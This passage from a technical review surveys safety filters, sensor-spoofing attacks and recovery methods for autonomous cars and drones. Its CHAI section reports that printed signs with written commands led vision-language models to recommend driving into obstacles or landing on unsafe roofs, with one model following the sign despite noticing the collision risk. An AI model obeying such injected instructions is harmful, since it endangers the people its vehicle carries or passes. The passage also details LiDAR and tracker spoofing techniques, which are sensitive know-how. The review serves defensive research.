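The same approach works against an attacker who has falsified either the camera reading of 60 m or the LiDAR reading of 45 m. If intact sensors are accurate to within 2 m, the true gap is either between 43 and 47 m or between 58 and 62 m. The car can act on the shortest plausible gap, 43 m, without identifying the falsified reading. At 20 m/s this leaves a margin of 3 m, and the barrier filter brakes at 4.25 m/s², which keeps the car safe in both cases.

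If the camera was right, the car brakes hard for a truck that is still 60 m away. An attacker who controls one of the two sensors can also stop the car on an empty road by reporting a truck that isn't there, and an accidental false detection has the same effect. Such a stop can cause a rear-end collision. If the car behind is travelling at the same speed, brakes equally well and has a driver who takes one second to react, it needs a gap of 20 m to stop in time, so a gap of 15 m is too short. A third range sensor would prevent these needless stops.

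*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory for linear systems without noise. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system but controls at most s sensors. As in secure state estimation, the software checks every group of sensors that might be intact, and a state is plausible if it fits all the readings from at least one such group. If the system is s-sparse observable, the number of plausible states is finite. The filter then imposes one barrier condition per plausible state and looks for a command that satisfies them all. Because the true state is among the plausible ones, the system stays safe as long as such a command exists at every step.

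Tan and colleagues also worked out which safe sets a designer can guarantee in advance against every possible attack. A set qualifies if its barrier function doesn't depend on anything the attacker can put in doubt. Their example is a vehicle that moves in a plane and has two sensors for each position and velocity coordinate. An attacker who controls one sensor can make the position ambiguous by making the two readings of a coordinate disagree. The velocity remains certain, because it can also be calculated from how fast the position readings change. The theorem therefore guarantees that the vehicle can be kept under a speed limit during any attack on one sensor, but not that it can be kept inside a given area.

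A fence may still hold in a particular case. In a simulation with three of the eight sensors under attack, the software found four plausible states, and the filter kept both the true path and the attacker's fictitious one inside the fence. This required checking 56 groups of sensors.

#### The Secure Safety Filter on a drone

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) added bounded measurement noise and tested the method on a real quadrotor. Noise turns each plausible state into a small region, and the filter applies a robust barrier condition to each one. Because a full quadrotor model is nonlinear, Tan and colleagues let the autopilot handle the fast motions and used a linear model of how the drone's horizontal velocity follows its commands.

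Tan and colleagues tested the Secure Safety Filter on a drone circling between four points inside a square fence with sides 3 m from its centre. The corners of the drone's path were 20 cm from the fence. The filter received two copies of the drone's horizontal position and velocity, eight measurements in all. The attack falsified one position measurement by fixing it at a constant value, adding random noise, scaling it down, or shifting it by 1.5 m. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the fenced area under the constant, scaled and shifted values. When the Secure Safety Filter was switched on, the drone returned and stayed inside.

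Under the shift attack, this protection reduces the area the drone can use. The filter couldn't distinguish position x from x + 1.5 m, so it had to keep both inside the fence. In theory, this forces the drone to turn back 1.5 m before the fence on one side, and Tan and colleagues did observe more cautious flight there. In an earlier simulation with a larger fence, a shift of only 0.5 m caused no violation even with the ordinary filter, because the drone had enough spare room.

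The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The second set of measurements was a copy of the first, with errors added in software to simulate an attack, so the two sets agreed perfectly when there was no attack. The guarantee also covered only one false measurement out of eight, whereas counterfeit satellite signals would probably distort both the position and the velocity from one set of sensors, making several measurements false at once. The theorem also assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is hard to verify in advance. When there was none, the drone received a command to stop. This is a sensible fallback for a hovering drone inside a fence, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air.

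In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), Tan, Ong and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear vehicles and tested it in simulation. Safety filters themselves rely on sensor data, so a stealthy attacker who controls enough sensors may be able to keep a filter from intervening.

#### Rejecting false laser returns

An attacker may falsify only some of the thousands of distances in a LiDAR scan. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to keep using the rest. The drone has a map of its surroundings and several estimates of its own position, each from different sensors. For each estimate, the software calculates the scan that the LiDAR should produce from that position and compares it with the actual scan.

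If a position estimate doesn't match the scan, either the estimate or part of the scan may be false. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can insert false points only within a horizontal angle of 8°. The software therefore divides the scan into sectors and leaves out one at a time until the rest matches. It then discards every position estimate that disagrees with the remaining scan and computes a command from the other estimates.

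The safety guarantee comes from a barrier certificate, a function similar to h that limits how quickly the risk can grow. Over T time steps, the vehicle stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − γ − cT, where the constants γ and c come from the certificate. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, for example, the guaranteed probability is 98% over 100 steps and zero over 9,900.

In a simulated delivery flight, the attacker shifted the readings of one of two navigation sensors by 20 m and added a false obstacle to the LiDAR scan. The method removed the false obstacle, rejected the shifted readings and kept the drone clear of the buildings. A comparison controller entered the unsafe area, but it was a weak baseline because it relied only on the attacked sensor.

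The 8° limit is based on spoofing hardware from an attack published in 2019, and better hardware could invalidate it. Relying on a map is a bigger problem for cars. A broken-down truck isn't on any map, and a truck 2.5 m wide takes up less than 4° of the scan from 40 m away, so the method would probably discard its laser returns as false. Zhang and colleagues left moving obstacles to future work.

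### GUARDIAN

The methods so far need someone to supply an error bound or a limit on the number of false sensors. GUARDIAN, the safety filter that Rober and colleagues tested on the taxiing aircraft, computes the effect of an attack on the state estimate during operation. It assumes an attacker who can change each value in the network's input by at most ε. In every control step, it does the following:

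1. The camera delivers an image, which may be altered. The original image differs from it by at most ε in every pixel, so a verification tool computes bounds on the network's estimate for all images within that range.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the largest error that the network makes on unaltered images. The true state must lie inside the resulting box.
3. The filter takes the proposed command and computes the lowest value V that could result after the next step, for any state in the box and any disturbance. If this value is zero or more, the command passes.
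4. Otherwise, the filter applies the command that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

The expensive part, computing V, happens in advance.

#### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control is safer in neighbouring states. The stopping car meets this assumption because braking harder never reduces the margin. On the left side of the runway, steering further right is safer in every state near the edge of the safe set.

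The second assumption is that the box is small enough. Whenever the filter intervenes, every state in the box must either belong to one such neighbourhood or be so far inside the safe set that no command can take it out in one step. A box that stretched from one edge of the runway to the other would violate this. Engineers can check the first assumption before the vehicle is used, but they can check the second only during operation, because the size of the box depends on the image.

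Under these assumptions, Rober and colleagues proved that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If the true state is safe, some command keeps it safe. The filter's command goes as far as possible in the direction that helps all the states concerned, so it is at least as good for the true state as that unknown command.

This argument works even if a crash is already unavoidable from some states in the box. Suppose the plausible gaps at 20 m/s range from 38 to 46 m. A car 38 m from the truck will crash whatever the command, so a filter that requires a command that is safe for every plausible state finds none. But a car that has been safe until now can't be at 38 m, and full braking is safe for every gap of 40 m or more.

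#### The runway test

An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the aircraft leave the runway when it had no filter, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on the runway. The aircraft could steer by up to 12° in either direction. The calculations took roughly a third of the 0.1 seconds available per step.

Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths with different starting points and disturbances, all consistent with the boxes that the filter had computed. Every path stayed on the runway. At 233 to 236 m along the runway, the box extended past the edge, and the filter ordered a full right turn. This was safe for all the sampled paths, as the theorem predicts. However, all the paths use boxes from one run with one attack, so they mainly check that the theorem works in this case.

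The guarantee depends on two numbers that come from outside the theorem. One is ε, which an attacker can exceed at a few pixels by placing a sticker in the scene. The other is the network's largest error on unaltered images, which Rober and colleagues expect engineers to determine by calibration after training. This will often be a statistical bound, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. If it fails, the true state may lie outside the box, and the theorem no longer applies. The test also used images of only 8 × 16 pixels, and verification bounds for a full camera image would take longer to compute and probably be looser.

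#### Comparison with barrier methods

In another test, a simulated vehicle used a network to estimate its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack caused larger errors when the landmarks formed a triangle than when they formed a square. GUARDIAN's boxes grew where the vehicle was most vulnerable, so the vehicle steered more cautiously there. GUARDIAN kept all the sampled paths safe, while an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter did not.

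Rober and colleagues then compared GUARDIAN with three barrier methods on a system with one state variable, whose sensor was much more sensitive to noise at one end of the safe set than at the other. At a noise level of 0.1, the measurement-robust and robust methods kept the system safe but were more cautious than GUARDIAN, while the adaptive robust method let the system leave the safe set at the sensitive end. At a noise level of 0.2, the measurement-robust method could no longer find a permitted command, and the robust and adaptive robust methods did not protect the original safe set. GUARDIAN still protected it.

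These results agree with the theorems about each method, but the example suits GUARDIAN well. With one state variable, V is easy to compute and one direction is always clearly safer. The barrier methods were also not designed to handle attacks.

GUARDIAN's proof covers systems with only one control input, such as the aircraft's steering angle. A single input can only go up or down, so "as far as possible in the safer direction" has a clear meaning. With steering and braking together, different plausible states may require different combinations. The vehicle in the landmark test had two inputs, but Rober and colleagues could split it into two independent systems with one input each.

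### When plausible states call for opposite commands

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the truck, is too close to stop but may have room to pass on either side. It should steer right if the truck is slightly to the left, and left if the truck is slightly to the right. A perception error of half a metre can make both positions plausible, and no single command is safe for both. The car could have prevented this dilemma by braking earlier, since stopping is safe wherever the truck is. A robust safe set therefore has to exclude some states from which a car with perfect perception could still avoid a collision.

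A follow-up paper, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), examines this problem. In its first test, a simulated robot had to get past a round obstacle directly between it and its goal. GUARDIAN, whose assumptions don't hold in this case, often failed to choose a side within the 20 seconds allowed and sometimes let the robot collide.

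A second method had similar but milder trouble. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to search for a single command that satisfies the barrier condition in all plausible states. The method was less cautious than the alternatives in the paper's own simulations. It avoided collisions with the obstacle but took a long time to get past it.

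Rober and colleagues split the barrier condition into two parts. Their filter assumes the worst plausible state when calculating how the margin would change without any command, but uses only the estimated state when calculating the command's effect. The estimate therefore determines which side the filter chooses. This makes the filter more decisive but leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the command may work less well in the true state than in the estimated one. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate the largest possible shortfall. The command is proven safe for that step if its safety margin covers the shortfall.

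In a second version, a neural network learns from simulated runs how much extra caution to apply. This version is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

The table shows how often each method failed in 1,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor with 12 state variables. GUARDIAN is missing because its grid would be too large.

| Filter | Collisions or other violations, smaller error | Same, error three times as large | Goal not reached in time, larger error | Computing time per step |
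|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, low setting | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, high setting | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive robust | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all plausible states | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Split condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Split condition, learned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

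With the smaller error, an ordinary barrier function is almost as safe as the other methods, so the choice of method matters mainly when perception is poor. Both new filters would be fast enough for a drone that corrects its path 100 to 250 times a second, but searching for one command that works for all plausible states takes 45 ms, which is too slow.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot tracked its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with an ordinary barrier function and in none of 10 with the learned filter. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, and no theorem covers the learned filter.

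## Experiments that attack the perception of cars and drones

The safety filters all rely on some limit, such as a maximum perception error or a maximum number of false sensors. Attack experiments test whether an attacker with a given kind of access can exceed such a limit. Success rates are hard to compare across experiments because some count images that a network misinterprets, some count wrong decisions, and only a few count vehicles that move dangerously.

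### An umbrella that attracts drones

Many camera drones can follow a person. The software draws a box around the person in each image and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone catches up. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patterned umbrella could make the box shrink while the person stood still. The attacker only has to be in the camera's view and needs no access to the drone.

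They flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how the tracking software worked. They counted a flight as a crash if the drone came within 0.5 m of the person, who could then hit it with the umbrella. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away and came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 m in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow a person at only about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of their flights, respectively. Some flights ended in high-speed collisions.

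With ten flights per model, the difference between 60% and 80% could easily be chance, and even the Mini 4 Pro might sometimes crash. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking more carefully than the lighter models. But it also started six times as far away, so the results don't show whether the tracking checks or the distance made the difference.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had designed it against an open-source tracking network, and on recorded video its success score against other open-source networks averaged 18%. An attack that scores low on recordings can therefore still work in flight.

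They also tested the patterns on a drone they had built, using tracking networks they knew completely. For safety, an operator carried this drone forwards until the box regained its original size. Two patterns brought it within 0.5 m from all seven starting distances. Neither was the pattern that worked on the commercial drones, so their success is weak evidence about products on sale.

Some versions of the attack were also meant to evade anomaly detectors. On recorded video, they cut one detector's alarm rate from 61% to 3%. Another detector still raised an alarm 52% of the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66% of the time, so it would be of little use where people carry umbrellas.

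### Hiding a pedestrian from LiDAR

An attacker who sends laser light into a LiDAR unit can hide real objects or create false ones. Earlier experiments on moving vehicles had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of about 15 m. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes roadside attacks from up to 110 m away.

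In the main test, a human drove a car with a LiDAR unit on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The car made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack |
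|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the Livox sensor, the pedestrian stayed hidden almost all the time until the car was 20 m away. Sato and colleagues give 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 28 m, so it would be even less likely to stop in time.

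The Hesai sensor has pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning laser pulse is one of its own. Sato and colleagues developed a stronger attack for such sensors, but it requires some knowledge of how the sensor scans. The attack worked well at distances beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, where the car would have to brake, it had no measurable effect, but the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack, which is dangerous by itself. The two sensors used different detection networks, so the pulse check may not explain the whole difference between them.

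The detections didn't affect the driving in these runs, so Sato and colleagues also attacked a test vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when there was. In another test, the vehicle was driving at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that didn't exist, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

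The collision is the study's most direct evidence of danger, but the vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby laser points, without a neural network, so the test revealed a weakness of the LiDAR rather than of learned perception. The car was also moving very slowly. This makes aiming easier but leaves the attacker less room for failure, because a car at 5 km/h can stop within about 20 cm if the obstacle reappears.

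The false wall required a LiDAR unit with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer units randomise their timing, which blocks this kind of attack. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, notes that such features defeat some strategies but not others. Sato and colleagues expect the hiding attack to be easy to detect because it leaves a distinctive random pattern in the scan. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the work, added detection.

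False laser returns can also make a vehicle miscalculate its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world demonstration of this on a robot travelling a long distance.

### Printed commands for vision-language models

Some research drones and cars leave high-level decisions to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. A drone might send it a picture of two rooftops and ask which is safer to land on. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sign with a written command could change such answers. Their attacker knows the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions and can try out signs on the model beforehand, but doesn't know the exact image the vehicle will take.

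They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Choosing a driving action (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
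| Finding a particular police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's preferred answer even when there was no sign. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 percentage points, so the 51% greatly overstates its effect. Burbano and colleagues say GPT-4o's rates were higher because it reads text better. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones probably read signs even better but may also have had more training against following such commands, so it is hard to predict how they would do.

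All these figures are based on answers to still images. For the landing task, Burbano and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the answer determined where the drone flew. The drone always flew to the clear roof when there was no sign, but it flew to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe.

They then placed printed signs in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. GPT-4o recommended driving on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. These rates again come from photos taken with the car's camera, not from counting collisions.

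In one answer, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and mentioned a possible collision, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign's instruction to proceed. The perception error was therefore small or zero, and a tighter bound on it would not have helped. A safety filter with its own measurement of the distance to the obstacle could have stopped the car regardless of the sign.

Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle must judge whether a written instruction is appropriate in its situation. Ignoring all text isn't a good solution, because a car has to follow temporary signs at roadworks.

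### From a fooled network to an unsafe vehicle

Many attacks on object recognition target stop signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detection networks recognised them at each distance. They then fed these recognition rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking, planning and braking.

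The most successful attack made the network it targeted miss the stop sign in 71% of cases. But in ten simulated runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

The 71% is misleading because it is an average over all distances, including those beyond 20 m, where that network never recognised even an unaltered sign. The average for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

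Another attack reduced sign recognition at 20 to 25 m from 80% to 38%, but at 15 to 20 m the network still recognised the altered sign in 90% of images. The car needed about 15 m to brake from 30 mph, so the tracking software registered the sign in time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. So the earlier result of zero was due at least partly to poorly designed attacks, and an attacker who understands the whole vehicle can cause many more violations.

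#### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tried the same three attack methods on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They didn't know what networks the cars used, so they designed the altered signs to fool publicly available networks. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph and checked whether it displayed them to the driver.

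Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

Three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed it. Even when the sign was visible for only one second and then disappeared for a minute, they reacted to it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could recognise it. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign and the attack works in 90% of them, the probability that the sign stays hidden is only 35%. Faking a sign is much easier. If the attack has a success rate of just 10% at each of the ten chances, the probability that the car registers the false sign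 at least once is 65%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has about six times as many chances to recognise the sign.

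#### How tracking and sensor fusion change the outcome

Tracking software usually keeps tracking an object for up to about 3 seconds after the last detection, so briefly failing to detect a stopped truck does little harm once the car is tracking it. To cause a collision, an attacker has to hide the truck before the car first detects it, or keep it hidden until the software stops tracking it.

But Zhang and colleagues explain that tracking can also help an attacker, because it can turn a false object that appears only in some frames into a continuous one. They consider it difficult to create a false object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR unit, where it would directly trigger hard braking. A false moving car further away may be enough, however, if the software predicts that it will cut into the vehicle's path.

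The effect of sensor fusion depends on what the software does when sensors disagree. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its LiDAR reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it on an empty road by fooling one sensor, but must fool both to hide a truck. If the car brakes only when both report one, the attacker must fool both to stop it on an empty road, but can hide a truck by fooling either.

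A camera might have spotted the inflatable car that Autoware hit, but Sato and colleagues doubt that sensor fusion is a sufficient defence, because many self-driving cars rely heavily on LiDAR and researchers have found weaknesses in the other sensors too. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware. They find that sensor fusion, feedback control and learned perception each have strengths against attacks that exploit these weaknesses, but that none is a complete defence.

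#### Results from newer driving systems

Networks that map images directly to a driving path have no separate tracking stage that could correct a false detection. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four such planners using recorded drives. Direct changes to the pixels led to a collision rate of 38.4%, but a physical patch that had to work in every scene reached only 13.6%. In one recording, a randomly textured patch counted as a successful attack on one planner even though the planner's collision rate had not changed. An attack's nominal success rate can therefore be a poor measure of danger even for these systems.

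*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that produce written reasoning, in simulations where the car's movements affected what it saw next. The harm depended on the model and the type of incident. The car driven by one model, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road even without an attack, which made the attack's effect hard to isolate.

Cars that share perception data can also be attacked through the data they receive. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attacker who sends other cars a false position for a stopped vehicle. The victim car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact.

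Some attacks do strongly affect the vehicle, however. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack in which a patch on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring needs correct information continuously, whereas a car approaching a stop sign needs to recognise it only once, early enough to brake.

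### Unknown attackers and untested vehicles

A success rate estimates how often an attack works against a particular vehicle under particular conditions. The risk in traffic also depends on how often people attempt attacks, which an experiment can't measure because the researchers decide when to attack. The cost of the equipment is at best a hint. An umbrella is cheap and easy to carry, while Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, but we can't infer from either fact how many people have a motive to attack.

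Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a vehicle is secure. Three failures in three runs, the result in most of the tests on commercial cars, are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. More runs would narrow that range, but only for the attack tested. A modified attack may still succeed, as the redesigned stop signs did in the same simulator where the earlier ones had always failed.

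Results from one vehicle don't transfer reliably to another either. One of the three sign attacks fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study but failed on all four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Testing only those four would have led to the wrong conclusion that the attack doesn't work on any commercial car.

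## Experiments with attack detection and recovery on vehicles

A vehicle can avoid crashing after a successful sensor attack if its software detects the false data early enough and can steer safely without it. The theorems on residual tests establish limits on detection, but only experiments can show how well detectors work in wind and how much time remains to recover after an alarm. Researchers have run these experiments mostly on drones and small ground vehicles (rovers). They usually falsify data from satellite navigation and motion sensors rather than cameras or LiDAR, and they insert the false values in software instead of sending real signals to the sensors.

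### Learning a vehicle's normal response

A drone commanded to roll by 10° takes a moment to get there, and its movement depends on its weight, shape and control software. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this response to check for attacks. They recorded 20 missions of each vehicle and fitted equations, which they call control invariants, that predict its movement from its current state and target. For one quadrotor, the fit stabilized after about five missions.

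During a mission, the program runs the equations over a window of a few seconds without using the sensors to correct the predictions. It averages the squared differences between predictions and measurements, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The averaging prevents a brief gust from setting off an alarm. At the end of the window, the program starts again from the measured state.

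Choi and colleagues tested an attack-detection program on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including four real vehicles. The attacks falsified sensor readings, motor commands or the controller's settings. The program raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per combination. In another 20 missions with attacks, it detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. On a real quadrotor and a real rover, the delay ranged from 0.1 seconds for disrupted roll readings to 1.1 seconds for an altered control setting, which took time to affect the flight. False satellite positions took 0.6 seconds to detect.

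The quadrotor crashed even though the alarm came within 0.1 seconds, because nothing acted on it. Many of the attacks were also crude, such as replacing the roll angle with random values, and a steadier attack would be harder to catch. The quadrotor's alarm threshold was 91 squared degrees, so a constant error of 9°, which squares to 81, would not raise an alarm.

In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) addressed this weakness with a physical model of the vehicle's motion and a test that, like CUSUM, accumulates small deviations. They tested SAVIOR on two open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles.

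### Flying on without the attacked sensor

The simplest way to continue after an alarm is to replace a false reading with a prediction. Choi, Kate and colleagues did this on six vehicles, including a real quadrotor and a rover, and prevented crashes under various attacks (*Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, 2020). But predictions drift from the true values when too few real measurements remain to correct them.

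Other methods stop using every sensor after an alarm and calculate the vehicle's movement from the last trusted state. This discards good data if most sensors are intact. In one test, an attack falsified a drone's satellite positions and accelerometer readings as it climbed to 10 m. The recovery software also ignored the intact altitude sensor, underestimated the drone's altitude, and took it up to 18 m.

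Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, ran that test to show why recovery needs a diagnosis. Their own system, DeLorean, examines how errors in all parts of the state developed over several time steps and infers which sensors probably caused them. It then estimates only the affected parts of the state from trusted records and a model of the vehicle, and keeps using the other sensors. In a similar test on a real drone, the deviation during the climb was at most 1.5 m. (The Secure Safety Filter that Tan and colleagues flew needs no such diagnosis, because it acts on all plausible states.)

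The trusted records must predate the attack. The detector caught an attack on all sensors at once within 3.3 seconds, but a subtle attack on satellite navigation alone could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean therefore keeps between 15 and 18.5 seconds of records, depending on the vehicle. A slow drone in open air may survive such a delay, but a car at 20 m/s covers 300 m in 15 seconds.

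Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean on three real drones and a real rover. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. Every mission succeeded when up to three of the five sensor types were under attack. When all five were under attack, 80% of missions succeeded, and the failed ones ended an average of 15.6 m from the destination. No vehicle crashed, but the tests included no obstacles.

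#### False alarms in a breeze

Dash and colleagues also flew a simulated drone in a 15 km/h wind without any attack. A detector based on SAVIOR raised false alarms in 4 of 20 missions, and two other detectors did so in 3 and 4. DeLorean's separate diagnosis rejected most false alarms and started a needless recovery in only 1 mission. With only 20 missions per method, the difference could be due to chance.

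Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the prediction error of their control invariants stayed small in winds of up to 25 m/s (90 km/h). The vehicles and settings differed, so this doesn't prove that control invariants are better, and a detector that tolerates strong wind may also miss larger attacks.

### Recovery that follows the mission's rules

A vehicle that avoids an immediate crash can still be in danger if it leaves its permitted area while recovering. In a simulated mission with a minimum altitude of 25 m, an earlier recovery method kept a drone from crashing during a gyroscope attack but let it drop to 15 m, where it could have hit an obstacle.

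In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained a neural network to recover from attacks without breaking 12 rules written in a formal language, such as "always stay more than 5 m from obstacles". During training in simulation, the network earned more reward the better it kept each rule, while a simulated attacker earned reward whenever the network failed. An version rewarded only for whether it kept each rule, not how well, broke rules in about 25% of cases even without attacks, whereas the final version broke none in 500 missions.

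SpecGuard takes control of the vehicle when a detector raises an alarm and gives it back when the attack ends. In simulated missions where one sensor's readings were falsified, the vehicle reached its destination in 92% of cases under obvious attacks and 90% under stealthy ones. None of the failures under obvious attacks was a collision. However, some of the rule violations that the attacks were designed to cause still happened: 13.5% under obvious attacks and 14.8% under stealthy ones. When Dash and colleagues attacked satellite navigation and the gyroscope together, 24% of the intended violations happened.

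The experiments also included 20 missions each on a real drone and a real rover. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all 20, without a crash. With only 20 missions, the rover's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

#### Why success rates differ between papers

The table gives the share of successful missions in simulation. PID-Piper, an earlier method from the same research group, computes commands with a learned controller. The last column comes from the SpecGuard tests under stealthy attacks, and the others come from the DeLorean tests.

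| Recovery method | One type of sensor false | Two types | Three types | All five types | One sensor false, SpecGuard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted sensor readings | 64% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| PID-Piper | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Distrusting all sensors | 90% | 84% | 84% | 82% | Not tested |
| DeLorean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 43% |
| SpecGuard | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 90% |

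Figures within the first four columns are comparable because all methods faced the same attacks. When three or more types of sensor gave false readings, vehicles using the two methods listed first crashed every time. DeLorean's advantage disappears when all five types give false readings, because it has no intact sensor left to use.

The last column isn't comparable with the rest, because a recovery success rate depends on the mission and the definition of success. DeLorean's success rate against a single false sensor was 100% in the original tests but 43% in the SpecGuard tests, although the same research group ran both. The SpecGuard tests included obstacles and counted a mission as successful only if the vehicle ended within 5 m of its destination, instead of 10 m. They may also have used a different version of DeLorean, since the SpecGuard paper describes it as steering with the vehicle's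 ordinary controller, whereas the original tests used a special recovery controller.

### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods try to speed up recovery or catch attacks that existing detectors miss. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025), false satellite signals make a drone descend by overstating its altitude. The recovery software replaces the false altitude with a prediction, and the drone recovered faster than with two earlier methods. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats alarms as uncertain evidence about which sensors to trust. It outperformed earlier methods under long attacks and attacks on several sensors, but only on a simulated cart that balances a pole.

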